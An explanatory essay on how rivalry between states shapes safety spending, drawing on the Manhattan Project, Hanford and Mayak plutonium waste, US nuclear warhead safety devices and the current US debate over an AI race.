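# Safety budgets in technology races: nuclear weapons, space, biodefence and AI

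## What the race argument is and how it can cut a safety budget

States often develop dangerous technology while a rival is, or seems to be, working on the same thing. Nuclear weapons, nuclear submarines, crewed space flight, biological research and artificial intelligence (AI) have all developed under such rivalry. All of them can also do great harm by accident, so someone has to decide how much money and time to spend on safety. The race argument is that spending money or time on safety makes the nation less secure, because a rival is close or ahead.

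American politicians now make the argument openly about AI. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) collects the Cruz remark and many like it, and summarises them as a bet that a month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring in the near term. Abiri thinks this is a bad bet, and not everyone on the list would put it so bluntly. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, invoked China in their 2025 submissions to the US government but also asked there for federal agencies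 able to test powerful models.

### Four premises

The race argument holds only if the rival is close, coming second would be very damaging, safety work slows the leader down, and the risk of an accident is smaller than the risk of losing. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

To show that a rival is close, an official has to know the rival's budget, staff and materials, and above all whether its leaders have decided to build the technology. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," writes the AI-policy scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to win a race to AI far cleverer than people. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has let advanced chips go to China, which would be odd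 if it were in a desperate race. The official also has to consider how the rival is likely to react. Mateusz, an analyst writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that an all-out American project could provoke the Chinese project that its backers say they are responding to.

How bad it is to come second depends on what a lead would bring and how long it would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find that advocates of an AI race usually assume a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Abiri counters with a public ranking of chatbots, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. These figures help the race argument by making the rival look close, but hurt it by making any lead look short-lived. A short lead is still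 very valuable if the winner can use it at once, so the evidence has to cover what the winner could do in those months.

Safety work does not necessarily slow the leader of a race. The DuPont company built the first large plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to make an atomic bomb. Many people had wanted a smaller reactor, but DuPont provided 2,004 spaces for fuel tubes and at first filled only 1,500. In September 1944 the reactor shut down because xenon, a product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. The engineers overcame the problem by filling the other 504 spaces. Without them, the historian Robert S. Norris says in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Robert S. Norris Interview*, the plutonium would not have been ready when it was. The example is imperfect, because the spare spaces were a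 margin against unknown trouble and did nothing to protect workers, but officials in a hurry tend to cut that kind of margin from a design.

The last premise, that an accident is the smaller risk, would take two probabilities and two estimates of damage, set side by side. Hardly anyone writes these down. Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, is a partial exception. Some physicists on the project had asked whether an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. In a 1959 article the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton's rule: if the odds of destroying the earth came out above about three in a million, he would stop. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, along with a calculation that the reaction would always lose more energy than it gained. "Better to accept the slavery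 of the Nazis," Compton added, according to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, than to risk ending mankind. (Horgan's retelling gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million. The physicist Hans Bethe told Horgan that he had never believed the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire.)

Compton was speaking long after the war and may have remembered his reasoning as neater than it was, but he named a specific limit and said how he would act on it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might come to tolerate a "double-digit" risk of losing control of the technology. Ten per cent, the lowest double-digit figure, is more than thirty thousand times Compton's limit. The warning is a forecast of how officials might reason, and nobody in government has announced such a tolerance as policy.

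### What a safety budget contains, and how it shrinks

A safety budget is everything that an organisation gives up for safety: money, staff, schedule time and performance.

Money here includes the resources it buys, such as computing power. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The company disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that it never kept the promise. An example for staff is the attempt in early 2025 by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to dismiss all federal employees still on probation. According to Rendall and colleagues, those employees included most of the federal staff working on AI, some of whom worked on AI safety.

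The builders of the first nuclear reactor were short of time. Compton had picked a site in a forest about 25 miles from Chicago, but the construction workers there went on strike in late October 1942, and the buildings clearly would not be ready before the end of the year. According to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, the physicist Enrico Fermi then offered to build the reactor on the university campus, under a disused football stadium. Waiting some weeks would have kept the experiment out of the city.

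Performance is the output or ability that designers and operators give up to keep a safety margin. A reactor that runs at lower power makes less plutonium each day. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) notes that the Hanford reactors often ran above their nominal 250 megawatts to speed production.

The simplest way to shrink a safety budget is to cut it, by removing safety spending or never granting it. Officials can also defer safety work, accepting it in principle but putting it off to a later year or a later model. If the work is never done, the deferral amounts to a cut that they never had to defend. Meanwhile the older equipment stays in service, and making it safe requires a retrofit, which adds a safety feature to machines already in use. Abiri summarizes the race argument in AI as "win first and tidy up later", which describes a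 deferral on a national scale. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the most attractive version of this idea in 2024, arguing that a country that builds a healthy lead now can later "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the winner then wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the present administration would.

A programme can also keep its safety money but lose the time to use it. At Hanford, engineers had to design and build the plant while scientists were still doing the research it depended on. The rush also increased spending on investigating possible failures. The American government's account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, on the Atomic Archive site, records that the project had to investigate every possible cause, even very unlikely ones.

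Two further forms of safety cut are easy to miss in a set of accounts, and the Chicago reactor shows both. One is a design that gives up safety for speed or performance. The reactor had no radiation shielding or cooling, according to the National Park Service, and its builders relied on control rods and Fermi's calculations. The other is weaker independent oversight, which is safety review by people who do not answer to those responsible for output or schedule. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Chicago, IL* reports that the committee supervising the work had judged the forest the safer place. Compton went ahead under the stadium without telling the committee or General Leslie Groves, the army officer in command of the project, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. James Conant, the chemist who advised the government on the bomb, found out in November. Hershberg's *Conant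 & the Bomb* says that his face reportedly turned white, but that he thought it too late to stop the experiment on safety grounds. The committee was hardly disinterested, since it wanted a bomb as much as Compton did, but it was the only check on the choice of site and it had no say. The reactor ran on 2 December 1942 without an accident.

### Three questions to ask of any case

A story about a race and a disaster is easy to tell afterwards. Three questions make it harder to get wrong:

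1. Did the people who decided make the race argument?
2. Did safety spending fall or slip?
3. Did harm follow from the missing safety?

Evidence that the deciders used the race argument should come from their own memos, minutes or testimony. A speech by somebody else about the enemy does not count for much. Showing that they cut safety spending requires a comparison, usually with what the engineers or safety staff had asked for. Showing that the cut caused harm requires evidence that the omitted measure would have prevented or limited the injury. Some cases involve only a near miss, in which luck or a single remaining safeguard prevented disaster, and these are evidence of danger even though nobody died.

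Safety spending can fall, and people can suffer as a result, without anyone mentioning a rival. One possible cause is thrift. The 2025 dismissals hit AI safety staff under a president who was proclaiming American dominance in AI, but they applied to probationary employees across the government. Secrecy can also cut safety spending, because it leaves fewer people who might object. By late 1942 the Manhattan Project divided its information so strictly that, in Hershberg's account, Conant was the only scientist able to judge the progress of the whole project. Pride contributes when an organisation resents outsiders' advice about its own equipment. Schedule pressure, from a late contractor or a promised date, also affects bridges and hospitals that have no foreign competitor.

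These causes can mix. Fear of Germany was present throughout the work at the Chicago laboratory, but the reactor was moved into the city because of a strike and Fermi's confidence in his calculations. Competition with Germany isn't needed to explain the poor housekeeping at Site B, another of the laboratory's buildings. At least ten workers there allegedly developed beryllium disease, and a laboratory doctor remarked on "rather distressingly poor housekeeping conditions".

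### The German bomb

The race argument is strongest when the contest is real, because delay itself can then cause deaths. Conant made that case in May 1942. He reasoned that German scientists had started in 1939 with the same facts as the British and Americans, and might be as much as a year ahead. He had some evidence. The Germans had seized a ton of heavy water, which is useful for reactors, and the Allies had intercepted instructions showing that German agents were asking about atomic weapons. "Three months' delay might be fatal," he wrote, since a dozen bombs on England might open the way to an invasion. If he was right, a three-month safety review could have led to more deaths than any accident it prevented.

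Conant wrote that there would be much less need for haste if the military judged the bomb merely "supplemental", a condition that people who repeat his argument tend to drop. He was arguing for money to pursue four production methods at once, and said nothing against safety. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, passed Conant's reasoning to President Roosevelt almost word for word, and Roosevelt approved the all-out effort on 17 June 1942.

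In the same month, June 1942, Germany turned away from the bomb. According to Popp and colleagues, Albert Speer, the munitions minister, became convinced that an atomic bomb was futile and put his resources into the V-2 rocket. "The US was actually chasing a ghost," Hershberg says in *James Hershberg's Interview* for Voices of the Manhattan Project. The German nuclear programme cost an estimated 10 million Marks over the whole war. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars, and the electricity for just one of its uranium plants cost nearly 8 million. Popp and colleagues conclude that a German bomb project "was never started", because German physicists never worked out how a bomb would function. The historian Mark Walker partly disagrees, holding that the scientists did try, with the means they had. *Are you really in a race?* lists among the German reasons for stopping that Werner Heisenberg,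 the leading physicist, could not guarantee that the reaction would not ignite the atmosphere, which was also Compton's worry.

The fear had some basis. Popp and colleagues think that Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940, though they rate the chance as very low. Groves also worried that the Germans would go faster by using forced labour and skipping safety precautions. The Allies knew little about German progress, which an official wartime report in the National Security Archive called "substantially unknown". The report allowed for a German head start of up to a year.

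Some of that ignorance was avoidable. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in open journals throughout the war. In Britain the physicist Rudolf Peierls read those from the first few years, found no sign of a crash programme and called his findings "on the whole" reassuring. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to a security officer that a German paper on uranium, taken at face value, suggested the Germans were far behind, but he cautioned that it might be a deliberate deception. Popp and colleagues concede that no prudent intelligence officer could have treated such limited evidence as proof. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010) says that Allied fears lasted until Alsos, the mission that searched for German nuclear work, reached Europe's laboratories in 1944. By then the American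 project had too much momentum to stop. It continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, with the war against Japan as its remaining purpose.

After the war, Americans both overestimated and underestimated the Soviet Union. In the 1950s they saw bomber and missile gaps that did not exist. Earlier, they had expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. An official who had learned from the German case to discount every alarm would have been wrong about the Soviet bomb.

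## Plutonium production at Hanford and Mayak

The plutonium in the Soviet bomb of August 1949 came from a secret complex in the Ural Mountains, now called Mayak. Its builders apparently modelled it on Hanford, which had made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Both plants started under heavy pressure to produce plutonium, and both put off dealing with their waste. People who lived downwind and downstream were exposed to radiation without being told.

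### From uranium to plutonium and waste

In a production reactor, uranium atoms split in a chain reaction, releasing neutrons and leaving fragments called fission products, which are far more radioactive than the original fuel. Some of the neutrons turn uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, into plutonium-239. Workers take the fuel out and leave it for some weeks while the shortest-lived fragments decay. A chemical separation plant then dissolves the fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium.

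One fission product, iodine-131, bubbles out of the acid as a gas and goes up the chimney. Most of the others stay in the liquid. They give off heat as they decay, so a tank of fresh waste needs cooling. Caesium-137 and strontium-90 have half-lives of about 30 years, so their radioactivity takes about three centuries to fall to a thousandth of its initial level. The liquid therefore needs a container that will last for generations. The plant can still make plutonium if a manager in a hurry shortens the wait, leaves the gas unfiltered, puts the liquid into temporary tanks or tips it into the nearest water.

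### Hanford

Between 1944 and 1947, Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air, according to ACHRE, a 1990s federal committee that investigated secret radiation experiments. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) The committee gives two reasons: plutonium was urgently needed, and people knew little about the dangers of iodine in the environment or how to trap it. Hanford's radiation safety staff did see early on that iodine was the most pressing hazard. The liquid waste went into tanks and, in ACHRE's words, "could be stored and dealt with later".

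After the war the chimneys became much cleaner. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the American programme in 1947, asked a panel to review safety at its plants. The panel concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate", so it accepted the race argument only for the war years. In 1948 the chairman of a commission group on chimney gases wrote that the commission wanted radioactive material removed as far as "humanly and economically feasible". He added that "no limit short of zero" would be satisfactory for the present because the risks were so uncertain.

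Hanford reduced its iodine emissions in two fairly simple ways. From 1948 it used scrubbers, which caught an estimated 90% of the iodine. Operators also let the fuel stand for longer, and by 1949 a wait of 90 to 100 days was common. Iodine-131 halves every eight days, so only about one part in 2,400 is left after 90 days. By 1949 daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak, even though plutonium production rose dramatically with the onset of the Cold War, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*. Hanford was thus spending more on safety during an arms race, though Americans still expected the Soviets to need years to build a bomb.

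Hanford was much slower to tell anyone about its pollution. During the war DuPont proposed a practice evacuation of the construction camp, but Groves refused because a drill "would cause a complete breakdown in the security of the project". In 1946 the plant sent the biologist Karl Herde round local farms to find out how much iodine had reached the livestock. Two security agents went with him and introduced him as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. His instrument supposedly measured the "health and vigor" of the animals. Herde held it against their thyroid glands, where iodine collects, while the owners were not looking. He recalled years later that news of a regional iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact".

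Concern about the Soviet Union also affected these decisions. When the commission drafted a public pamphlet on radioactive waste in 1948, the Defense Department objected that describing Hanford's methods of reducing contamination might help the Soviets hide their own plants. The commission decided to publish it in October 1949, without specific numbers. In 1954, as Hanford was expanding, its manager Herbert Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to public fishing. He and others worried about the effect on public relations. Another concern was that figures on the river would let an outsider work out how much plutonium the plant was making. Hanford did not warn the public about the fish or release the figures until many years later.

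### The Green Run

The Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output from the gases they gave off. In late 1948 and early 1949 it tested its instruments on flights near American plants. The instruments could detect Hanford from no more than two miles away, because Hanford had cut its emissions. After the Soviet nuclear test, the Air Force needed a better method soon. On 25 October 1949 it agreed with the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which now ran Hanford, that the plant would deliberately make a much larger release.

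Early on 3 December operators dissolved "green" fuel, which had cooled for only 16 days, and left the scrubbers off. After 16 days a quarter of the iodine-131 remains, about 600 times as much as after 90 days. ACHRE puts the release at roughly 8,000 curies of iodine, and a later reanalysis puts it at about 11,000. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a total of almost 28,000 curies for all radioactive material. GAO also found that the plant had deliberately relaxed some of its safety procedures.

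The weather did not meet the planners' specifications, but Jack Healy of the radiation safety staff gave the go-ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The plume hung over the area for several days, and readings on vegetation reached 400 times the permanent limit meant to protect livestock. Parker reported that the risk to personnel had been "negligible", but added that his safety staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests".

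In the Green Run, officials did set safety aside because of a rival. The planners had written that detecting chimney gases was "of great importance to the intelligence requirements of the country", and the Green Run was a step towards finding out how far the rival had got. It may not have helped much. A 1952 commission report on detecting foreign nuclear work mentions it only in a list of times a certain instrument had been used.

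The harm was probably small as well. ACHRE estimated 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 people, or about one chance in 25 of a single death. But the planners could not have known this, because in 1949 nobody yet understood that people, especially children, take in most of the radioactive iodine by drinking milk from cows that graze on contaminated grass. Healy thought that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known about the milk. The government kept the release classified until 1986.

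### Mayak and the Techa River

Construction of the Soviet plant, Mayak, began in November 1945, reportedly with some 70,000 prisoners from 12 labour camps, and the first reactor started in June 1948. From 1949 the plant discharged liquid waste into the Techa, a small river. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) puts the total radioactivity discharged at about 10<sup>17</sup> becquerels, or 2.7 million curies. The main English-language account of the waste is *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993), whose title uses one of Mayak's secret names.

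About 28,000 people lived in 38 villages along the Techa, and the river was the main source of drinking water for many of them. Cochran and colleagues count 124,000 people exposed along the whole river system, none of whom received a warning. A radiation survey finally took place in the summer of 1951, with the worst results in Metlino, a village of 1,200 people seven kilometres downstream. Its inhabitants received an average dose of 140 rem, equal to about 800 years of background radiation in a city with fairly high natural levels. The authorities banned the use of river water in Metlino that August and evacuated the village in 1956. Between 1953 and 1960 they moved some 7,500 people away from the upper river.

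In September 1951 the plant instead began sending its most radioactive liquid to Lake Karachay, a shallow lake with no outlet. The plant had no working storage tanks until 1953, five years after the first reactor started, and it kept putting medium-level waste into the lake for decades afterwards. By 1990 the lake held about 120 million curies of caesium-137 and strontium-90, about 45 times as much of the two substances as the Chernobyl accident released. In 1967, after a dry winter and a hot summer, wind blew dust from the exposed lake bed over an area where 41,000 people lived.

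### The explosion of September 1957

The 1953 tanks were a serious piece of engineering. The plant's builders designed a buried concrete hall, lined with stainless steel, for 20 steel tanks of 300 cubic metres each, with cooling water flowing around them. Cochran and colleagues describe how the system then failed in stages.

Some of the monitoring instruments broke, and the radiation in the hall was too strong for anyone to repair them. As liquid evaporated, the tanks became lighter and floated upwards, which broke the seals on the pipes and let waste into the cooling water. The cooling water now had to be treated in the same section that processed the waste, which did not have enough capacity. The operators therefore switched from continuous to "periodic" cooling of the tanks. The cooling stopped working in one unmonitored tank. The waste dried out, the nitrate and acetate salts in it heated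 to about 350°C, and on the afternoon of 29 September 1957 they exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. The blast threw the tank's metre-thick concrete lid 25 metres.

The tank had held about 20 million curies of radioactivity. About 90% of it fell close by, and about 2 million curies drifted north-east in a cloud over 217 towns and villages with 270,000 inhabitants. The authorities evacuated the three nearest villages, with about 1,100 people, within one to two weeks. The next evacuations began about eight months later, after people had eaten the contaminated 1957 harvest. In all, about 10,700 people had to leave.

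The 1957 accident at Mayak comes closer than anything at Hanford to a complete causal chain from missing safety spending to harm. With more treatment capacity, the operators could have cooled the tank constantly, and it would not have boiled dry. Working instruments would have given them a warning.

### The toll in illness

The health studies find fewer deaths than the size of the releases might suggest. *Solid cancer mortality in the Techa River cohort (1950-2007)* (2013) followed 29,730 people who had lived by the river in the 1950s. By the end of 2007, 2,303 of them had died of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph). Radiation caused an estimated 50 of these deaths, about 2%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from about three deaths to about a hundred.

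The effect on leukaemia is easier to see, because strontium settles in bone and irradiates the marrow. In the combined Urals cohorts, the average marrow dose was seven times the stomach dose, according to Shishkina and colleagues. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* cites analyses that attribute about 40% of 50 leukaemia deaths along the Techa to radiation. Among some 21,400 people who lived under the cloud of 1957, radiation caused an estimated 26 of 1,039 deaths from solid cancer over 50 years. The three estimates add up to just under a hundred deaths among people living near the plant.

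Workers at Mayak come on top of that. Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues (2015), in *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers*, studied 25,757 of them and found that deaths from cancers other than those of the lung, liver and bone rose with the dose of gamma radiation. (They left out those three organs because plutonium collects there.)

Radiation exposure spread over years may also be more harmful than regulators assume. *Radioepidemiological studies in the Urals* (Akleyev, 2021) reports that a dose received over years caused as much cancer as the same dose received at once, and concludes that international recommendations underestimate the risk of chronic exposure by half. The US Department of Energy funded the Urals studies from 1994 but stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Many results were still awaiting publication in December 2025, according to *Radiation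 studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025).

ACHRE estimated that the iodine Hanford released from 1945 to 1947 would cause about 1.6 cases of thyroid cancer among 3,200 people. Even if Akleyev is right that the true risk is double, the estimate rises only to about three cases. But the number comes from a model, and many residents do not believe the government's reassurances. Tom Bailie, who farmed near the plant, told the committee in 1994 about a "death mile" where he said every family had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer. ACHRE doubted that any federally funded study, however well conducted, could convince people like Bailie, and blamed this on decades of secrecy.

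### Haste, ignorance and secrecy

Hanford's wartime releases had at least two causes, the rush for plutonium and ignorance about iodine, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. After the commission's advisers judged the wartime risks too high, Hanford reduced its iodine emissions within about two years. This suggests that fear of the Soviets had not been the main obstacle to reducing them.

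Ignorance is a weaker excuse at Mayak, because the danger to a river was foreseeable. The Americans had started secret research on the Columbia's salmon at the beginning of their own project, and people were drinking from the Techa. Soviet officials banned the use of river water in Metlino in the same summer as the survey, which suggests they had not checked it for contamination in the previous two years. A plant that does not measure its pollution avoids paying for both the survey and any action the findings would have required.

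The dates at Mayak suggest haste. The reactor started running in 1948, but the plant discharged its waste into the river from 1949 and only began using tanks in 1953. The Soviet Union was behind a rival that had already used two atomic bombs, so Mayak's managers could have made a very strong form of the race argument, but the dates don't prove that they did. Cochran and colleagues attribute the contamination to "poor waste management practices", which could equally describe a plant with no foreign rival.

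Secrecy made all of this worse in both countries. If farmers near Hanford had known about the iodine, they could have kept their children off the milk or complained to their congressman, who could have asked for money for filters. In the Urals, the plant's closed town did not appear on Soviet maps until 1989. Villagers kept using parts of the forbidden zone after 1957, partly because they lacked clean pasture and partly because they had no official information about the contamination. Rivalry between the two countries was a reason for some of the secrecy, such as the Defense Department's objection to the pamphlet, but Herde's disguise was mainly meant to deceive the farmers.

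### The bill, and whether care would have slowed production

The Department of Energy estimates that finishing the clean-up of Hanford will cost between $364 billion and $589.4 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Cost to finish cleaning up Hanford site could exceed $589 billion* (2025). The American Nuclear Society's *DOE nuclear cleanup costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the department estimated the remaining work at all 15 sites its clean-up office has left would cost more than $500 billion. It gives a yearly budget of about $8.5 billion, at which rate the work would take almost 60 years.

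The department's accounts showed environmental liabilities of $544 billion for fiscal 2024, including more than $417 billion for the clean-up office, the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business reports. The upper estimate for Hanford is larger than the office's whole liability, so the figures clearly rest on different assumptions.

Any money Hanford spent on waste during the war came out of the $2 billion spent on the Manhattan Project, very roughly $35 billion at today's prices. Even the lower estimate for cleaning up Hanford is about ten times the cost of the whole project. Wartime haste did not cause all of that cost, because most of the plant's production came later and permanent disposal would have cost money even at a carefully run plant. Part of the bill also depends on decisions that officials are making now. GAO estimates that the department could save up to $210 billion, more than a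 third of the upper estimate, by setting the remaining low-activity waste in grout, a cement-like mixture.

Handling the waste more carefully would have slowed production less than one might expect. If a plant stores its fuel for two more months before processing it, the first plutonium arrives two months late, but monthly output is then the same as before, provided the plant has room for the waiting fuel. In 1945 two months mattered a great deal to the people in charge. By 1949 Hanford routinely waited longer. The scrubbers did not delay the plutonium either, because they treated the gas after it had left the fuel.

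Building 20 tanks in a concrete hall was a small job compared with building the rest of the Mayak complex, which took tens of thousands of prisoners. Starting on the tanks in 1946 would probably have caused a delay of months at most. Cooling them in 1957 was a harder problem, because the cooling water had to go through the same treatment equipment as the waste. Without more of that equipment, the operators could keep the tanks cool only by processing less fuel.

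## Safety devices for American nuclear warheads, 1968 to 1990

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept some bombers in the air day and night with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a Soviet surprise attack could not destroy its whole bomber force on the ground. Some of these planes crashed. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the crew died and two bombs fell to earth. The physicist Sidney Drell wrote many years later that one switch in one of the bombs, which stayed off, "was all that prevented a full-yield nuclear explosion". Charlie Burks, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the weapons' electrical parts, said the same kind of switch had moved by accident in some thirty other incidents.

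In January 1966 another B-52 collided with an aircraft over Palomares, in southern Spain. Seven men died, and three of the bomber's four bombs fell on land. Two years later a third B-52, also carrying four bombs, crashed and burned on the ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. In these weapons a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds the plutonium and squeezes it when it goes off. That explosive detonated in two of the Palomares bombs and all four of the Thule bombs, scattering the plutonium. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, because the designers had made the weapons "one-point safe". The explosive has to go off at several points at once to squeeze the plutonium properly, and an impact usually sets it off at only one.

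Crews spent four months removing contaminated ice, snow and debris from Thule, and the Air Force stopped flying bombers on alert with nuclear weapons. It had already reduced the flights after Palomares. The supposed reasons were that the flights had become expensive and missiles had taken over the most urgent targets, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department. Under what the Pentagon called Quick Reaction Alert, the bombers now waited on the ground with their weapons loaded, ready to take off at short notice.

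### The 1968 standards

The military wrote the requirements for each nuclear weapon, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid its laboratories to design and build it. A typical requirement in the 1960s was that the chance of a premature nuclear explosion from a random component failure must not exceed one in a million. Nobody had specified whether this meant per weapon, per accident or per year for the whole stockpile.

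Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the commission, noticed the problem in 1967. Suppose the figure meant one in a million per weapon, and the country had 10,000 weapons. Then the national risk was

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,

or about one chance in a hundred that a weapon would go off by accident somewhere. No one in authority could accept such a risk politically, Stevens writes. Sandia's engineers told Walske that they had been designing for one in a million per accident, which is a very different promise.

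On 14 March 1968 Walske issued new standards, which required that the chance of a premature nuclear explosion in normal storage and operation not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In an "abnormal environment", such as a fire or a crash, the limit was one in a million per accident. For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons that each just met the first limit, the total risk in normal conditions would be about one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The Pentagon recorded 31 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1968. If each had involved one weapon that just met the second limit, together they would have added about three in 100,000.

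The standards had two large gaps. They applied only to future weapons, so the thousands already in service could stay as they were. They also covered only nuclear explosions and set no limit for scattered plutonium, the harm that had occurred at Palomares and Thule. Stevens, the new head of nuclear safety, asked a small group at Sandia to work out what risk of scattering the public would accept. The group concluded that a numerical goal would have to be too strict for weapon designers to work with. Bob Peurifoy, later Sandia's director of weapon development, wrote in 2012 that the Pentagon still had no such goal.

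Walske also told the commission that, as he understood it from the laboratories, the standards would not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. This assurance probably helped get the standards accepted, but it also meant that nobody had set aside money to meet them.

### Strong links, weak links and a safer explosive

Sandia set up its nuclear safety department in July 1968. Stevens remembers asking for about half a dozen technical staff and two years of funding, on the understanding that they would improve safety by orders of magnitude or return to ordinary development work. He admits that this agreement may have been mainly in his own mind, but he used it to motivate the staff.

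Experience could not show whether a weapon met the new standard. Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, *Command and Control* (2013), counts 23 weapons that had been directly exposed to fire without detonating. Even if the real risk were 12% per fire, 23 fires in a row would pass without a detonation about one time in twenty. Showing by experience alone that the risk was below one in a million would take roughly three million fires without a detonation.

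The department therefore tried to understand how weapons fail. Stan Spray's group burned, baked and crushed components, and found that accidents could create electrical connections as well as break them. Charred insulation conducted electricity. Solder that was supposed to melt and break a circuit could flow back and reconnect it. The safing switch on an older bomb responded to ordinary 28-volt direct current, which a damaged aircraft might easily deliver through a crossed wire.

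Spray's and Stevens's groups designed a system that depended much less on luck. It works in three steps:

1. A barrier encloses the detonators and the parts that fire them, and keeps out stray electricity.
2. Power can enter only through strong links, which are tough switches built to stay open in a crash or a fire. A strong link closes when it receives a unique signal, a pattern of pulses that a short circuit or lightning is extremely unlikely to imitate.
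3. Inside the barrier are weak links, parts that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fail early in a fire. By the time the heat is great enough to damage the strong links or the barrier, the weapon is already dead.

Engineers called the system enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It does not protect the high explosive from a direct blow, which was the problem at Palomares and Thule. The laboratories recommended insensitive high explosive for that purpose in 1972. The Drell panel, three physicists who advised the House Armed Services Committee in 1990, compared it with conventional explosive. An impact at about 100 miles an hour can detonate conventional explosive, but insensitive explosive needs 1,200 to 1,300 miles an hour. A charge of about a thousandth of an ounce will set off conventional explosive, while insensitive explosive needs more than four ounces. However, insensitive explosive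 has about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

Sandia had also tried to protect ordinary explosive by putting it in a stronger bomb. In Project Crescent, which ran from 1968 to 1970, engineers surrounded the dangerous parts with a hard case and thermal insulation. Scale models showed that the bomb would have to be several inches wider and heavier, which Stevens notes the Air Force would probably not have liked. The project had more success with its electrical parts, including an early switch operated by a train of pulses.

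### The Fowler letter

Peurifoy became director of weapon development in September 1973. He read the accident reports, which he said scared the hell out of him, and decided that every new design would have the new electrical system. This was fairly easy because the military kept ordering new weapons and Sandia was designing them from scratch anyway. The Air Force supported the devices as long as it did not have to modify its aircraft, give its crews extra tasks or pay.

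Getting safety devices into the older weapons was much harder. On 1 February 1974 Peurifoy's side asked Sandia's top managers to back a retrofit of the older bombs. Two vice-presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that recommending a retrofit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on challenging research. The managers agreed with them. In April Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the proposal to General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons programme at the commission in Washington, but he did not act on it.

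Fowler then put the warning in a letter to Graves dated 15 November 1974. He proposed a ten-year programme in which the government would retire or retrofit seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four more. In the meantime, he wrote, the government should tell the secretary of defence about the risk and keep the old weapons off alert except for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". That exception left the Pentagon to explain which missions were urgent enough to justify the risk.

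Don Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who had succeeded Walske, was offended. In Schlosser's account, he replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Sandia invited Cotter and Graves to look at circuit boards that Spray had burned, and both men reacted angrily. Cotter's office still required insensitive explosive in the one new bomb then in development. In May 1975, the Pentagon and the commission's successor agency ordered a study of the entire existing stockpile.

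Stevens describes the response to the letter as mostly delaying actions, although he also praises the quality of the 1975 study. Both can be true, because a good study takes time and the bombs stayed on alert while it ran. Dick Brodie, an Air Force colonel who had been Cotter's executive secretary, retired and went to work for Peurifoy. In 1977 Brodie used the study to draw up a timetable for retiring, retrofitting or replacing the worst weapons within the capacity that the laboratories and factories already planned to have.

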